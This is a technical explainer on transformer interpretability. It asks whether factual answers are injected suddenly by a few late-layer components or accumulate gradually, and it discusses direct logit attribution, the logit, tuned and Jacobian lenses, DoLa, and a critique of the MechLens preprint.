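# Late-layer answer injection in transformers: are facts inserted suddenly by a few components or built up gradually?

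## What answer injection means and how a transformer forms a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model ranks "Paris" first. It computes this ranking by passing the prompt through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and eighty in Meta's LLaMA-65B. Researchers can check which word would rank first if the computation ended partway through the stack. Often "Paris" ranks first only in the later layers, and there are two quite different explanations for that.

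Answer injection is the hypothesis that a few late components add most of the evidence for a specific answer within a few layers. On this view, the model may have already narrowed the answer to a city name before those layers, but almost nothing in it favours Paris over Rome. The rival hypothesis, gradual accumulation, is that many components over many layers each add a small part of the evidence, and "Paris" becomes the top prediction late only because that is when its total overtakes the others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) starts from the gradual hypothesis and treats each layer as "performing an incremental update to a latent prediction" of the next token.

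Both hypotheses predict that the answer appears late, so its late appearance alone can't show which is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct or suppress a fact inside a model. A researcher might be able to find and edit a handful of responsible components, but this would be much harder if hundreds contribute.

### From the prompt to a score for every token

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The model first replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture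 in terms of the residual stream, which is convenient for asking where an answer comes from.

Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through a dozen or more attention heads working in parallel and then through an MLP layer (which many papers call an FFN, for feed-forward network).

At the final position, which here holds the token "of", an attention head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, transforms the vectors there with its own matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe moving information from one token to another as the fundamental action of a head, and note that the choice of positions is separable from the choice of what to copy. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the word "of" carries no information specific to the tower, so all of that information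 has to reach the final position through attention heads.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe one interpretation in which each neuron responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. A neuron that responded to the Eiffel Tower and added a vector favouring "Paris" would literally be a stored fact.

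After the last layer, the model uses only the residual stream at the final position to predict the next token. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by the output matrix (the "unembedding" in many papers), which has one column per vocabulary token. The result is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

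The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Rome", "Paris" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the two logits are. A component that adds 5 to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Dividing the score among components

Because heads and MLP layers add to the residual stream and never replace it, the final vector is a plain sum:

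$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{l}$$

Here x⁰ is the embedding of the last token, a with indices l and h is the output of head h in layer l, and m with index l is the output of layer l's MLP, all at the final position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the sum contains 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs, and the embedding, for a total of 157 vectors. GPT-2 large has 36 layers of 20 heads, which gives 757 vectors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls this additive structure the key property behind attribution analysis.

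Multiplying a sum by the output matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up the results, so the logit of "Paris" would split into 157 pieces straight away if the final normalisation did not stand in between. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number (together these form γ) and adds a learned offset β. Only the division causes trouble, because σ depends on the whole vector at once. The usual remedy is to run the model, record σ, and from then on treat it as a constant. The logit of a token t is then

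$$\text{logit}(t) = \sum_{c} \frac{(c-\bar{c})\odot\gamma}{\sigma}\cdot u_t \;+\; \beta\cdot u_t$$

where c runs over the 157 vectors, c̄ is the mean of the entries of c, ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry, and u with index t is the token's column in the output matrix. (Models such as Llama 2 use a variant that skips the subtraction of the mean, which shortens the formula.) Each term in the sum is a number in logit units, positive if the component pushed the token up and negative if it pushed the token down. Computing these numbers is direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) takes the division a step further and splits each head's term by the position it drew on. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, that would give the amount of the "Paris" score that a given head brought over from the position of "Tower".

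Real contributions often partly cancel. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the method to a model instructed not to use a certain word, and measures what raises or lowers that word's logit. When the model obeyed, the MLP layers in the late part of the network (layers 22 to 27) contributed +9.7 to the logit and attention contributed −1.2. When it failed to obey, they contributed +12.4 and −0.8. So the MLP layers favoured the forbidden word even in the successful cases, and attention weakly opposed it. The phrase "most of the evidence" therefore needs some care. In the successful cases, the MLP layers supplied 114 percent of the net contribution from these layers, because attention offset part of their contribution.

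A token can also become the top prediction without any component ranking it first. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines how a one-layer transformer completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the last token "E" has to follow "IN". The logit of "E" is the sum of three contributions, one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention and one from the MLP. The direct path favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION", but "E" wins because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly. A single layer can't show whether an answer forms early or late, but here the answer accumulates from several contributions and can't be credited to one component. The study also warns that some contributions are noise, caused by fitting many connections into a small residual stream, so a large term in an attribution table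 doesn't guarantee that the connection is useful.

Direct logit attribution can also mislead when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. Elhage et al. had seen hints that some components do this by adding the negative of the earlier output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al.) confirmed it in a four-layer transformer, where certain heads consistently remove the output of earlier heads. If one head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and a later head cancels that output, the attribution lists two large effects, +3 and −3, although together the heads leave the logit unchanged.

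Treating σ as fixed is also a simplification. Attribution describes a single run, and removing a component would change σ and, with it, every other term in the sum. The sum therefore can't be used to predict how removing a component would affect the output, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Timing, concentration and origin

The word "injection" combines three claims about an answer: that it arrives late, that only a few components supply it, and that it was not in the model's working state until those components added it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

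Timing is the layer at which the answer becomes readable. The standard tool for measuring it is the logit lens, which the blog post *interpreting GPT* proposed. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, giving a provisional ranking of tokens. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model later uses.

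Concentration describes how few components account for most of the answer's logit, and direct logit attribution is the natural way to measure it. Origin describes whether those components retrieved the fact themselves, or moved or translated something that earlier layers had already retrieved.

Three invented eight-layer models show how timing and concentration differ. The numbers are how much each layer's attention and MLP together add to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". All three start with "Rome" ahead by 6 and end with "Paris" ahead by 2.

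| | Spread over all layers | One early layer | One late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Layer 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | +1 | +8 | 0 |
| Layer 4 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 6 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 7 | +1 | 0 | +8 |
| Layer 8 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Final lead of "Paris" | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| "Paris" takes the lead in | layer 7 | layer 3 | layer 7 |

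Only the right-hand column fits the injection hypothesis. The middle column is just as concentrated, but early. The left-hand column is late but not concentrated at all. "Paris" overtakes "Rome" in the same layer in the left and right columns, so recording only that layer would not distinguish the two models.

Probabilities make the confusion worse. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates. In the left-hand model, the probability of "Paris" is under 1 percent after layer 1 and 12 percent after layer 4, then rises to 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent over the next four layers. On a graph, the answer seems to arrive in the second half of the network because the softmax bends the curve, even though every layer added the same amount to the logit difference between the two words. Ranks can mislead in the same way, since many tokens may have logits within about one of each other, and a modest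 increase can move a word ahead of many of them.

Each layer also contains several components. The +8 in the right-hand column might come from one MLP, from one head, or from twelve heads that each add two thirds of a logit. In the last case, the increase would happen late and within a single layer, but it would come from more than a few components.

The table doesn't show where the information behind each contribution came from. Suppose the +8 in layer 7 comes from one attention head. That head may have copied information from the position of "Tower", where an MLP in a much lower layer had already added what the model stores about the Eiffel Tower. The attribution leaves out that MLP's contribution because the sum includes only what components added at the final position. The head would look like the source of "Paris" even though it only copied the information from an earlier position.

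Something similar can happen without any change of position. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits a head's influence into a direct effect, which is the head's output multiplied by the output matrix, and an indirect effect, which is how that output changes what later layers do. Direct logit attribution counts only the direct effect and attributes the rest to the later components. Elhage and colleagues found that the columns of the output matrix mostly interact with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for indirect effects. An early component could store "the capital of France" in the remaining dimensions, and it would not show up as "Paris" in the logit lens or the attribution until a later MLP layer translated it.

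*Beyond Importance* (2026) gives an idea of how large the indirect part can be. In GPT-2 small, the study swapped the output of the first MLP layer between 500 matched pairs of factual prompts, which disturbed the answers. Holding the late attention and MLP layers at their values from before the swap removed 82 percent of the disturbance, measured as variance. The late MLP layers accounted for 57 percent on their own and late attention for 17 percent. Most of what the first MLP layer contributes to a factual answer therefore passes through late components, and an attribution would credit it to them. This doesn't show that the first MLP layer stores the fact, because a swap that early may simply change which entity the rest of the network responds to.

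Stored facts are more often located in the middle of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), relying on earlier work, places them in the middle MLP layers. If that is right, late components could still supply nearly all of the final logit for "Paris", even though the fact had been in the residual stream for many layers. The injection hypothesis could then be correct about when the logit rises and how few components raise it. How far the earlier presence of the fact would weaken the hypothesis depends on what its proponents mean by it, which few writers specify.

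### Where the word comes from

"Answer injection" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Most papers relevant to the hypothesis use their own terms, and those that use the verb "inject" tend to do so in passing.

The best-known instance is in *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), whose main subject is a way of generating text that contrasts the predictions of late and early layers to favour true statements. *DoLa* reports that LLaMA-7B still changes its predictions for names and dates in the last few layers, and describes the model as "potentially injecting more factual knowledge into the predictions". It is uncertain how well the method carries over to other models, since *Steering off Course* (2025) tested it and two other steering methods on 36 models and found a large variance in performance.

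The word "potentially" is worth keeping when quoting this claim, although the paper drops it elsewhere and says that the higher layers "inject more factual knowledge". That phrase comes from an example in which the model must rank "Olympia" above "Seattle". The example's caption says that the probability of "Olympia" rises gradually from the lower layers to the higher ones, but a few pages later the paper describes contrasting the layers before and after "a sudden change". The paper therefore describes the answer's arrival as both gradual and sudden. It measures how far each layer's predictions are from the final layer's, which gives evidence about timing. It does not divide the answer's logit among heads and MLP layers or count the components involved.

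*Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), contains a much stronger version of this claim. It says that researchers who apply direct logit attribution to factual recall often find that "a single knowledge-producing layer provides the vast majority of the probability boost" that the right answer receives. This means that most of the boost comes from one layer, and "knowledge-producing" also implies that the knowledge originates there. The book cites no study for this.

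The book's own formula would not support it either. In the derivation above, all components share one σ, taken from the final residual stream, so their terms add up to the logit. Van Duijn and colleagues instead normalise each layer's output separately before multiplying it by the output matrix. This gives every layer's output the same length (leaving aside the learned γ and β), so a layer that adds a short vector in the direction of "Paris" scores as high as one that adds a long vector in that direction. The resulting numbers need not sum to the logit, so they cannot show that one layer provides the vast majority of it.

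In their other example, "Paris" jumps from 100th place to first at layer 14, which they take to suggest that the heads or the MLP in that layer retrieve the fact. But a jump in rank is only evidence of when the answer rose. The left-hand model in the table could also produce one, as could a head that copied the answer from another position. The same chapter also describes the transformer as refining its output iteratively and not "in a single leap", so it would be unfair to say the textbook favors injection. Its sentence is still the clearest statement of what the strong hypothesis would have to show.

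Other authors use "injection" for a process elsewhere in the network. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) studies how attention and MLP modules "inject" factual associations into the representation of the subject. It tests this by setting the modules' updates to zero at the subject's last token ("Tower" in the running example), five layers at a time. Injection in this sense could happen early, and the answer could still emerge either suddenly or gradually at the final position later on.

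In other work, researchers do the injecting. *Memory Injections* (2023) studies prompts that mention their subject only indirectly, such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". Its hypothesis is that the model fails to recall the Great Barrier Reef while processing the prompt. The method converts the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef" into a vector by applying the output matrix in reverse, scales that vector, and adds it to the attention output of a chosen layer while the model runs. This raised the probability of the correct next token by up to 424 percent in GPT-2 small on machine-generated prompts, where the average probability of the right answer was initially below 0.1 percent. On handwritten prompts, the best gain for the same model was 45 percent.

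In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), "injection" means swapping in a hidden state from elsewhere, which changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in one part of the network and has no effect in the other. The word is used differently in work on whether models can report on their own internal states. The post *qwen introspection* follows Anthropic in using it for adding a concept vector to the model's activations, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects perturbations and then looks for the attention heads that help the model report them. All these experiments show that a model's output responds to a vector someone has inserted, but not whether an undisturbed model ever adds its own answers in that way.

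## What intermediate layers predict

Researchers can track how a model arrives at "Paris" without intervening in its computation. They run the model once, save the residual stream after every layer, and convert each saved vector into a ranking of tokens. Most claims that answers appear late rest on these readings. The readings take little compute and reveal something about timing, but the result depends heavily on how researchers convert the vectors and which quantity they plot.

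### The logit lens as a running total

Take GPT-2 small, whose final vector is the sum of 157 vectors. After layer 8, the residual stream at the final position contains 105 of them: the embedding, 96 head outputs and 8 MLP outputs. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020, puts this partial sum through the final normalisation and the output matrix as if it were complete:

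$$\text{lens}_k(t) = \text{Norm}\Big(x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{l,h} + m^{l}\Big)\Big)\cdot u_t$$

Here k is the number of layers included, and the other symbols mean the same as in the full sum. At k = 12 the formula gives the model's real logits. At k = 8 it gives the logits the model would produce if layers 9 to 12 added nothing.

Applying the lens after every layer therefore gives a running total of the amounts that direct logit attribution lists one by one. The match isn't exact, because the lens divides each partial sum by that sum's own standard deviation σ. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 12 before the division and σ is 2, so the lens shows a lead of 6. If the next layer adds a large vector that favours neither city but raises σ to 3, the lead drops to 4. Dividing every partial sum by the σ of the final vector removes the discrepancy.

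nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate layer ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the token that the model finally chose was usually close to the top of the ranking. The post describes all this as a smooth convergence.

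Training usually includes weight decay, which is close to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a layer's weights have to grow in proportion to what it adds, one layer that adds 8 incurs a penalty of 64, while eight layers that add 1 each incur a total penalty of 8. This is a reasonable argument for expecting gradual accumulation wherever any layer could make the addition. The argument is weaker for factual answers, because a layer can't add evidence for "Paris" at the final position until some information about the Eiffel Tower has arrived there.

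The same post includes an exception to the smooth pattern. The prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens's output until the very last layers. The model didn't need to recall a stored fact, because the word was already in the prompt. An answer's late appearance therefore doesn't show by itself that a layer has retrieved a stored fact.

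### Why a jump in probability need not be a jump in evidence

As the invented eight-layer models showed, the softmax can make steady gains in a logit look sudden. A second example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that the logits of all the rival tokens stay fixed, and that their exponentials sum to e¹⁰. The answer's logit is 4 at the first reading, and each of the next five layers adds 2. If the answer's logit is a, its probability is

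$$p = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{10}}$$

| Reading | Answer's logit | Logit minus 10 | Probability | Rise since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −6 | 0.2% | |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 8 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 5 | 12 | +2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 6 | 14 | +4 | 98% | 10 points |

Two of the five layers account for 78 percent of the rise in probability but only 40 percent of the rise in the logit.

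A graph of probabilities can also hide a real jump. If a layer moves an answer from −12 to −4 on the scale of the third column, it adds 8 logits, but the probability only rises from 0.0006 percent to 1.8 percent. A later layer that moves the answer from −2 to 0 adds only 2 logits but raises the probability from 12 to 50 percent, so its contribution looks larger on the graph.

Ranks can mislead in a similar way, and the direction of the error depends on how one reports them. Suppose the logits of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the answer's logit starts at the mean and rises by 2 in each of four layers. Its rank goes from about 25,000 to 8,000, then to 1,100, 70 and 3. On a plain graph of rank, the first layer seems to produce most of the improvement. A researcher who instead records when the answer enters the top 10 would credit the last layer,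 because the answer crosses that threshold there.

Neither problem affects the answer's lead over a named rival, measured in logits after each layer with the same σ throughout. In the table, this lead would rise by 2 every time. If a paper gives only probabilities, the reader can compute the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which reproduce the third column. Log-odds compare the answer with all its rivals together, so they also rise when a layer pushes the rivals down. The lead over a single rival leaves out the other tokens, so it is worth looking at both measures.

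Even with a good measure, averaging over prompts can make sudden injection look gradual. Suppose a 30-layer model is tested on 30 prompts, and on each prompt a different layer supplies the whole answer. The average then rises by the same small amount at every layer, just as it would if each answer built up gradually. Only curves for individual prompts can separate the two cases, and papers mostly report averages.

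### Correcting the lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and of the small OPT-125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the last token the model had read. The lens was also biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction over many texts differed from the model's own average by 4 to 5 bits. A gap of 4 bits means that, on a geometric average, the lens gives the tokens the model favours a sixteenth of the average probability the model gives them. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

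One problem with the logit lens is that it substitutes zeros for the outputs of the missing layers. The last layers may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and the output matrix was trained with that vector present. If so, the logit lens shows a large change in those layers on every prompt, and this change is not evidence that the model is recalling "Paris" there. The other problem is that models represent the same information in different directions at different layers, which the study calls representation drift.

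The tuned lens makes one correction for each problem. It multiplies the vector x after layer k by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b, both specific to that layer, before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_k(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_k x + b_k)$$

Researchers leave the model unchanged and train A and b to match the lens's prediction as closely as possible to the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Training therefore does not reward the lens for learning facts the model lacks. To test whether the lens uses the same information as the model, the study erased directions from layer 18 of Pythia 410M one at a time. The directions that changed the lens's output most also tended to change the model's output most (rank correlation 0.89).

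However, this kind of training can make the tuned lens date an answer too early, because it rewards predicting the final output by any route. Suppose the vector after layer 10 contains "Eiffel Tower" and "city" but not yet "Paris". If A can translate that combination into "Paris", the tuned lens will rank "Paris" first at layer 10, before the model itself has computed that answer. The logit lens tends to date answers too late, because when an answer is written in directions it can't decode, the answer doesn't show up until later layers rewrite it. A date on which both lenses agree is therefore more reliable than a date from either alone.

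*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the tuned lens does skip ahead in this way on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. It introduces a third instrument, the Jacobian lens, which uses the matrix

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{k}_{t}}\right]$$

The fraction describes how a tiny change to the vector at position t after layer k would alter the final vector at that position or a later one, t′. The method averages this over positions and a thousand prompts to get J, multiplies the intermediate vector by J, and then proceeds as the logit lens does. If J is the identity matrix, the method reduces to the logit lens. In the study, the two agreed closely in the last several layers. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens picks up words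 the model is likely to produce later, as well as the next token.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Midway through the copied text, the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers, "seven" at later ones, and the next fragment of the word being copied at the last few. In this example, the arithmetic was finished before the last few layers, which prepared the next output token. If factual recall works similarly, the last layers could make prominent an answer that earlier layers had already retrieved.

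The Jacobian lens is still new, and an informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium found it worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. The replication fitted the matrices on at most 150 text sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a reason not to assume that the new lens is better everywhere, but it is weak evidence about large models.

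### Early guesses and what replaces them

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* is the most detailed attempt to describe the whole sequence of intermediate predictions. It applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as they continued Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at random points. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75 percent of the top-ranked predictions, compared with 33 percent at the output. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of the top-ranked tokens from early layers with a different final prediction. The paper calls this process "guess-then-refine".

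It is less clear whether the early layers really contain guesses. A trained lens would produce common words from a vector with no useful information, because that is the safest prediction. The logit lens shows mostly rarer tokens in the same layers. To test whether the loss function produced the pattern, the study retrained the tuned lens after cutting the weight of the word "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent early prediction, which makes that explanation less likely, although the test covered only one word.

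The replacement rate is also limited evidence about injection, because it only measures changes in the top-ranked token. When "the" ranks first in layer 3, evidence for "Paris" may already be growing, or there may be none.

To test factual recall, the study used questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts, and recorded the first layer at which the correct answer's token reached a given rank, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. Single-token answers first reached the top rank at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer reached it at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12.

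The last result makes sense for an answer like "New York City", because "City" often follows "New York" in English and predicting it takes hardly any knowledge of where the Statue of Liberty is. It is less clear why the first token of a long answer needs ten more layers in Pythia than a one-token answer. The study suggests that the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. Another possible reason is that tokenisers give single tokens to common words, so longer answers are on average rarer names, which would be harder to recall anyway. When the models gave wrong answers, longer answers needed no more layers than short ones.

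In this study, a one-token answer such as "Paris" first appears, on average, near the middle of Pythia and somewhat past the middle of Llama 3 8B. This counts against any general claim that facts appear only at the end. However, the averages come from the tuned lens, which tends to skip ahead, and that would make them too early.

The order was clearer on multiple-choice questions and sentiment labels, where the options were fixed. The models usually moved the permitted options to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network and chose among them in the second half. For sentiment, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" on average until the last layer. This first stage is compatible with the injection hypothesis, but the result doesn't show how many layers contribute to the final choice.

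### Where tokens settle

A stricter measure of timing than the first appearance is a token's settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same until the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* calls essentially the same quantity prediction depth, and compared it in Pythia 12B with the point in training at which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. Settling late is partly a sign of difficulty, since questions that the model took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers in all eleven tasks measured, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66.

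*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to measure settling layers in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In five of the six, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share was 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B and 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, the one exception. The median token in gpt-oss-20B settled 87 percent of the way through the model's 24 layers.

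These numbers describe generated text in general. Hu used nine prompts, on metallic glasses, machine learning and films, and counted every generated token, including punctuation. Llama-3.1-8B was the only one of the six models without further training after pretraining, and its output became repetitive, with only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048. Repeated text is easy to predict, which may be why so few of its tokens settled late, and the 33 percent figure could be too low for normal prose. The comparison also assumes that the logit lens reads the middle layers of all six models equally well, which the lens's record on GPT-Neo and BLOOM gives reason to doubt.

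The definition also has a weakness, which is that a small change can determine where a token settles. If two words are only 0.1 logits apart, a late layer that shifts their difference by 0.2 can change which one ranks first, and the token then counts as settling in that layer. Hu also found that the entropy of the lens's prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell sharply around the middle of the network, well before the top token settled. After that drop, only a few candidates still had much probability, and a small change may be enough to decide between close candidates. The distance to the final prediction fell gradually with depth, though this was again an average over many tokens. Late settling is therefore compatible with either a large injection or a small adjustment between words that many earlier layers had already promoted.

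### DoLa and a pattern that did not generalise

The idea that factual tokens in particular change late goes back to work on the first LLaMA models. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues built the decoding method DoLa on it. For each new token, DoLa reads predictions from a set of earlier layers with the logit lens and picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores every token t by

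$$\log \frac{q_{\text{final}}(t)}{q_{\text{early}}(t)}$$

where q is the probability at the final or the chosen early layer. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.02 to 0.30. "Seattle" scores 0 and "Olympia" scores 2.7, so DoLa prefers "Olympia" even though the model's own output ranks it second. A filter excludes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, since otherwise an absurd word could win by rising from almost nothing.

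The observation about names and dates that motivated DoLa came from LLaMA-7B's answer to a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. In that answer, the middle layers' predictions already matched the output for "was", "the" and words copied from the question, but not for names and dates.

Chuang and colleagues supported this contrast with a count over a dataset of sentences with labelled names. When the next token was part of a name, the layer whose prediction was furthest from the final one was layer 22 or higher in 58 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for other tokens. But the sentences came from the dataset rather than from LLaMA, so the model may often have been predicting something other than the name that followed. The distance measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, also has a maximum. Layers that give high probability to a different token from the final one all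 score close to that maximum, so tiny differences decide which is furthest. Names are also harder to predict than words like "was", so the gap between the two percentages could reflect general difficulty rather than factual recall.

The study's tuning results don't point to a single late layer range either. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa worked best when it chose its early layer from the upper half of LLaMA-7B. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers a true continuation of a text to false ones, it worked best with the lower half.

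*Steering off Course* tested DoLa on ten models from seven families in 2025 and found little benefit outside LLaMA 1 and Pythia. On one TruthfulQA score, which measures how much probability a model gives the true answers, LLaMA 1 7B improved from 0.41 to 0.52 and Pythia-6.9B from 0.37 to 0.52. Llama 2 7B rose only from 0.43 to 0.44, Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.49, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Trying other layer ranges and filter settings made little difference. The original DoLa paper had reported 0.64 for LLaMA 1 7B, but it had left out the final softmax when computing the score.

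To find out why, the study plotted the probabilities of true and false answers layer by layer. The patterns differed between models, but in each model both kinds of answer stayed near zero and then spiked at the same layer. The steepness of the spikes is weak evidence, for the reasons in the worked example. The fact that true and false answers rose together matters more. A layer that adds 5 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome" makes "Paris" far more probable relative to the rest of the vocabulary, but not relative to "Rome". On a graph of the correct answer alone, that layer would appear to supply the fact, even though it only promoted cities.

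## Recent claims that facts appear only in the last layers

The most direct claim that facts arrive suddenly comes from *MechLens* (Gao, 2026), a preprint from June 2026. *MechLens* argues that factual knowledge "does not gradually emerge across layers" and becomes readable abruptly at the end of the network, a pattern Gao calls late crystallization. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 85.9 percent of correct answers reportedly never enter the logit lens's top ten tokens before the last layer.

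The 85.9 percent includes every correct answer that the model never ranks highly at all, and Gao doesn't report how many of those there are. Without that count, the figure doesn't settle when most facts appear in that model. Even with it, the figure wouldn't show how many components are responsible or where their information comes from.

### The factual emergence point

Gao applies the logit lens after every layer and records the first layer at which the correct answer a ranks tenth or better:

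$$\text{FEP}(a) = \min\{\,l : \text{rank}_l(a) \le 10\,\}$$

FEP stands for factual emergence point, and the rank is the answer's place in the lens's ranking after layer l. If the answer never enters the top ten before the last layer, Gao sets its FEP to the last layer and counts the answer as late. The main test uses TruthfulQA's 817 questions and tracks only the first token of each correct answer.

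| Model | Layers | Counted as late | Mean FEP | Mean FEP of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 30.8 | about 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 27.4 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 27.3 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 46.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 29.4 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 26.3 | 24 |

(Gao elsewhere gives 70.4 percent for Llama and 26.8 percent for Mistral.) The last column is not in the preprint but can be calculated from the others. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9 percent of the answers have an FEP of 28 and the overall mean is 27.3, so the remaining 14.1 percent must average (27.3 − 0.859 × 28) / 0.141, or about 23.

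Gao also claims that facts emerge beyond 80 percent of the depth in every model, but this depends on the answers that were assigned the last layer by default. Without the late group, the mean depth is 72 percent in Llama, 76 percent in Mistral and only about 43 percent in Pythia.

Gao suggests that Mistral's low rate may come from its sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a head can attend, but acknowledges that this is only a correlation. The explanation seems unlikely, because a sliding window makes no difference until the text is longer than the window, and TruthfulQA questions are usually a sentence long.

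### Answers that never arrive

The largest row in Gao's table of emergence points, "final / never", combines answers that emerge only in the last layer with answers that never emerge. The preprint also doesn't report how many correct answers are in the top ten of the model's actual output. The share of answers that emerge in Qwen2.5-7B's last layer could therefore be anywhere from zero to 85.9 percent.

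*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows how much this can matter, because it reports the two groups separately. It applied the tuned lens to 204,800 tokens of text in a 12-layer model and recorded the earliest layer at which each correct next token ranked first. This was the last layer for only 3.0 percent of the tokens, while 53.0 percent never ranked first at any layer. Gao's rule would count all 56 percent as late, although about 19 in 20 of them never ranked first. The proportions may differ in Gao's data, because *Darkness Visible* used ordinary text and a stricter threshold.

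Many correct answers to TruthfulQA questions are probably missing from the top ten. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions in *TruthfulQA* so that some people would answer them falsely, and the best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent. Gao's three main models succeed on only 19 to 22 percent of the questions in a multiple-choice version, where a model has to give the correct answer a higher probability than every false one. These scores don't measure how many answers are missing, because a correct answer can be in the top ten even when a false one beats it, but they make a large number plausible.

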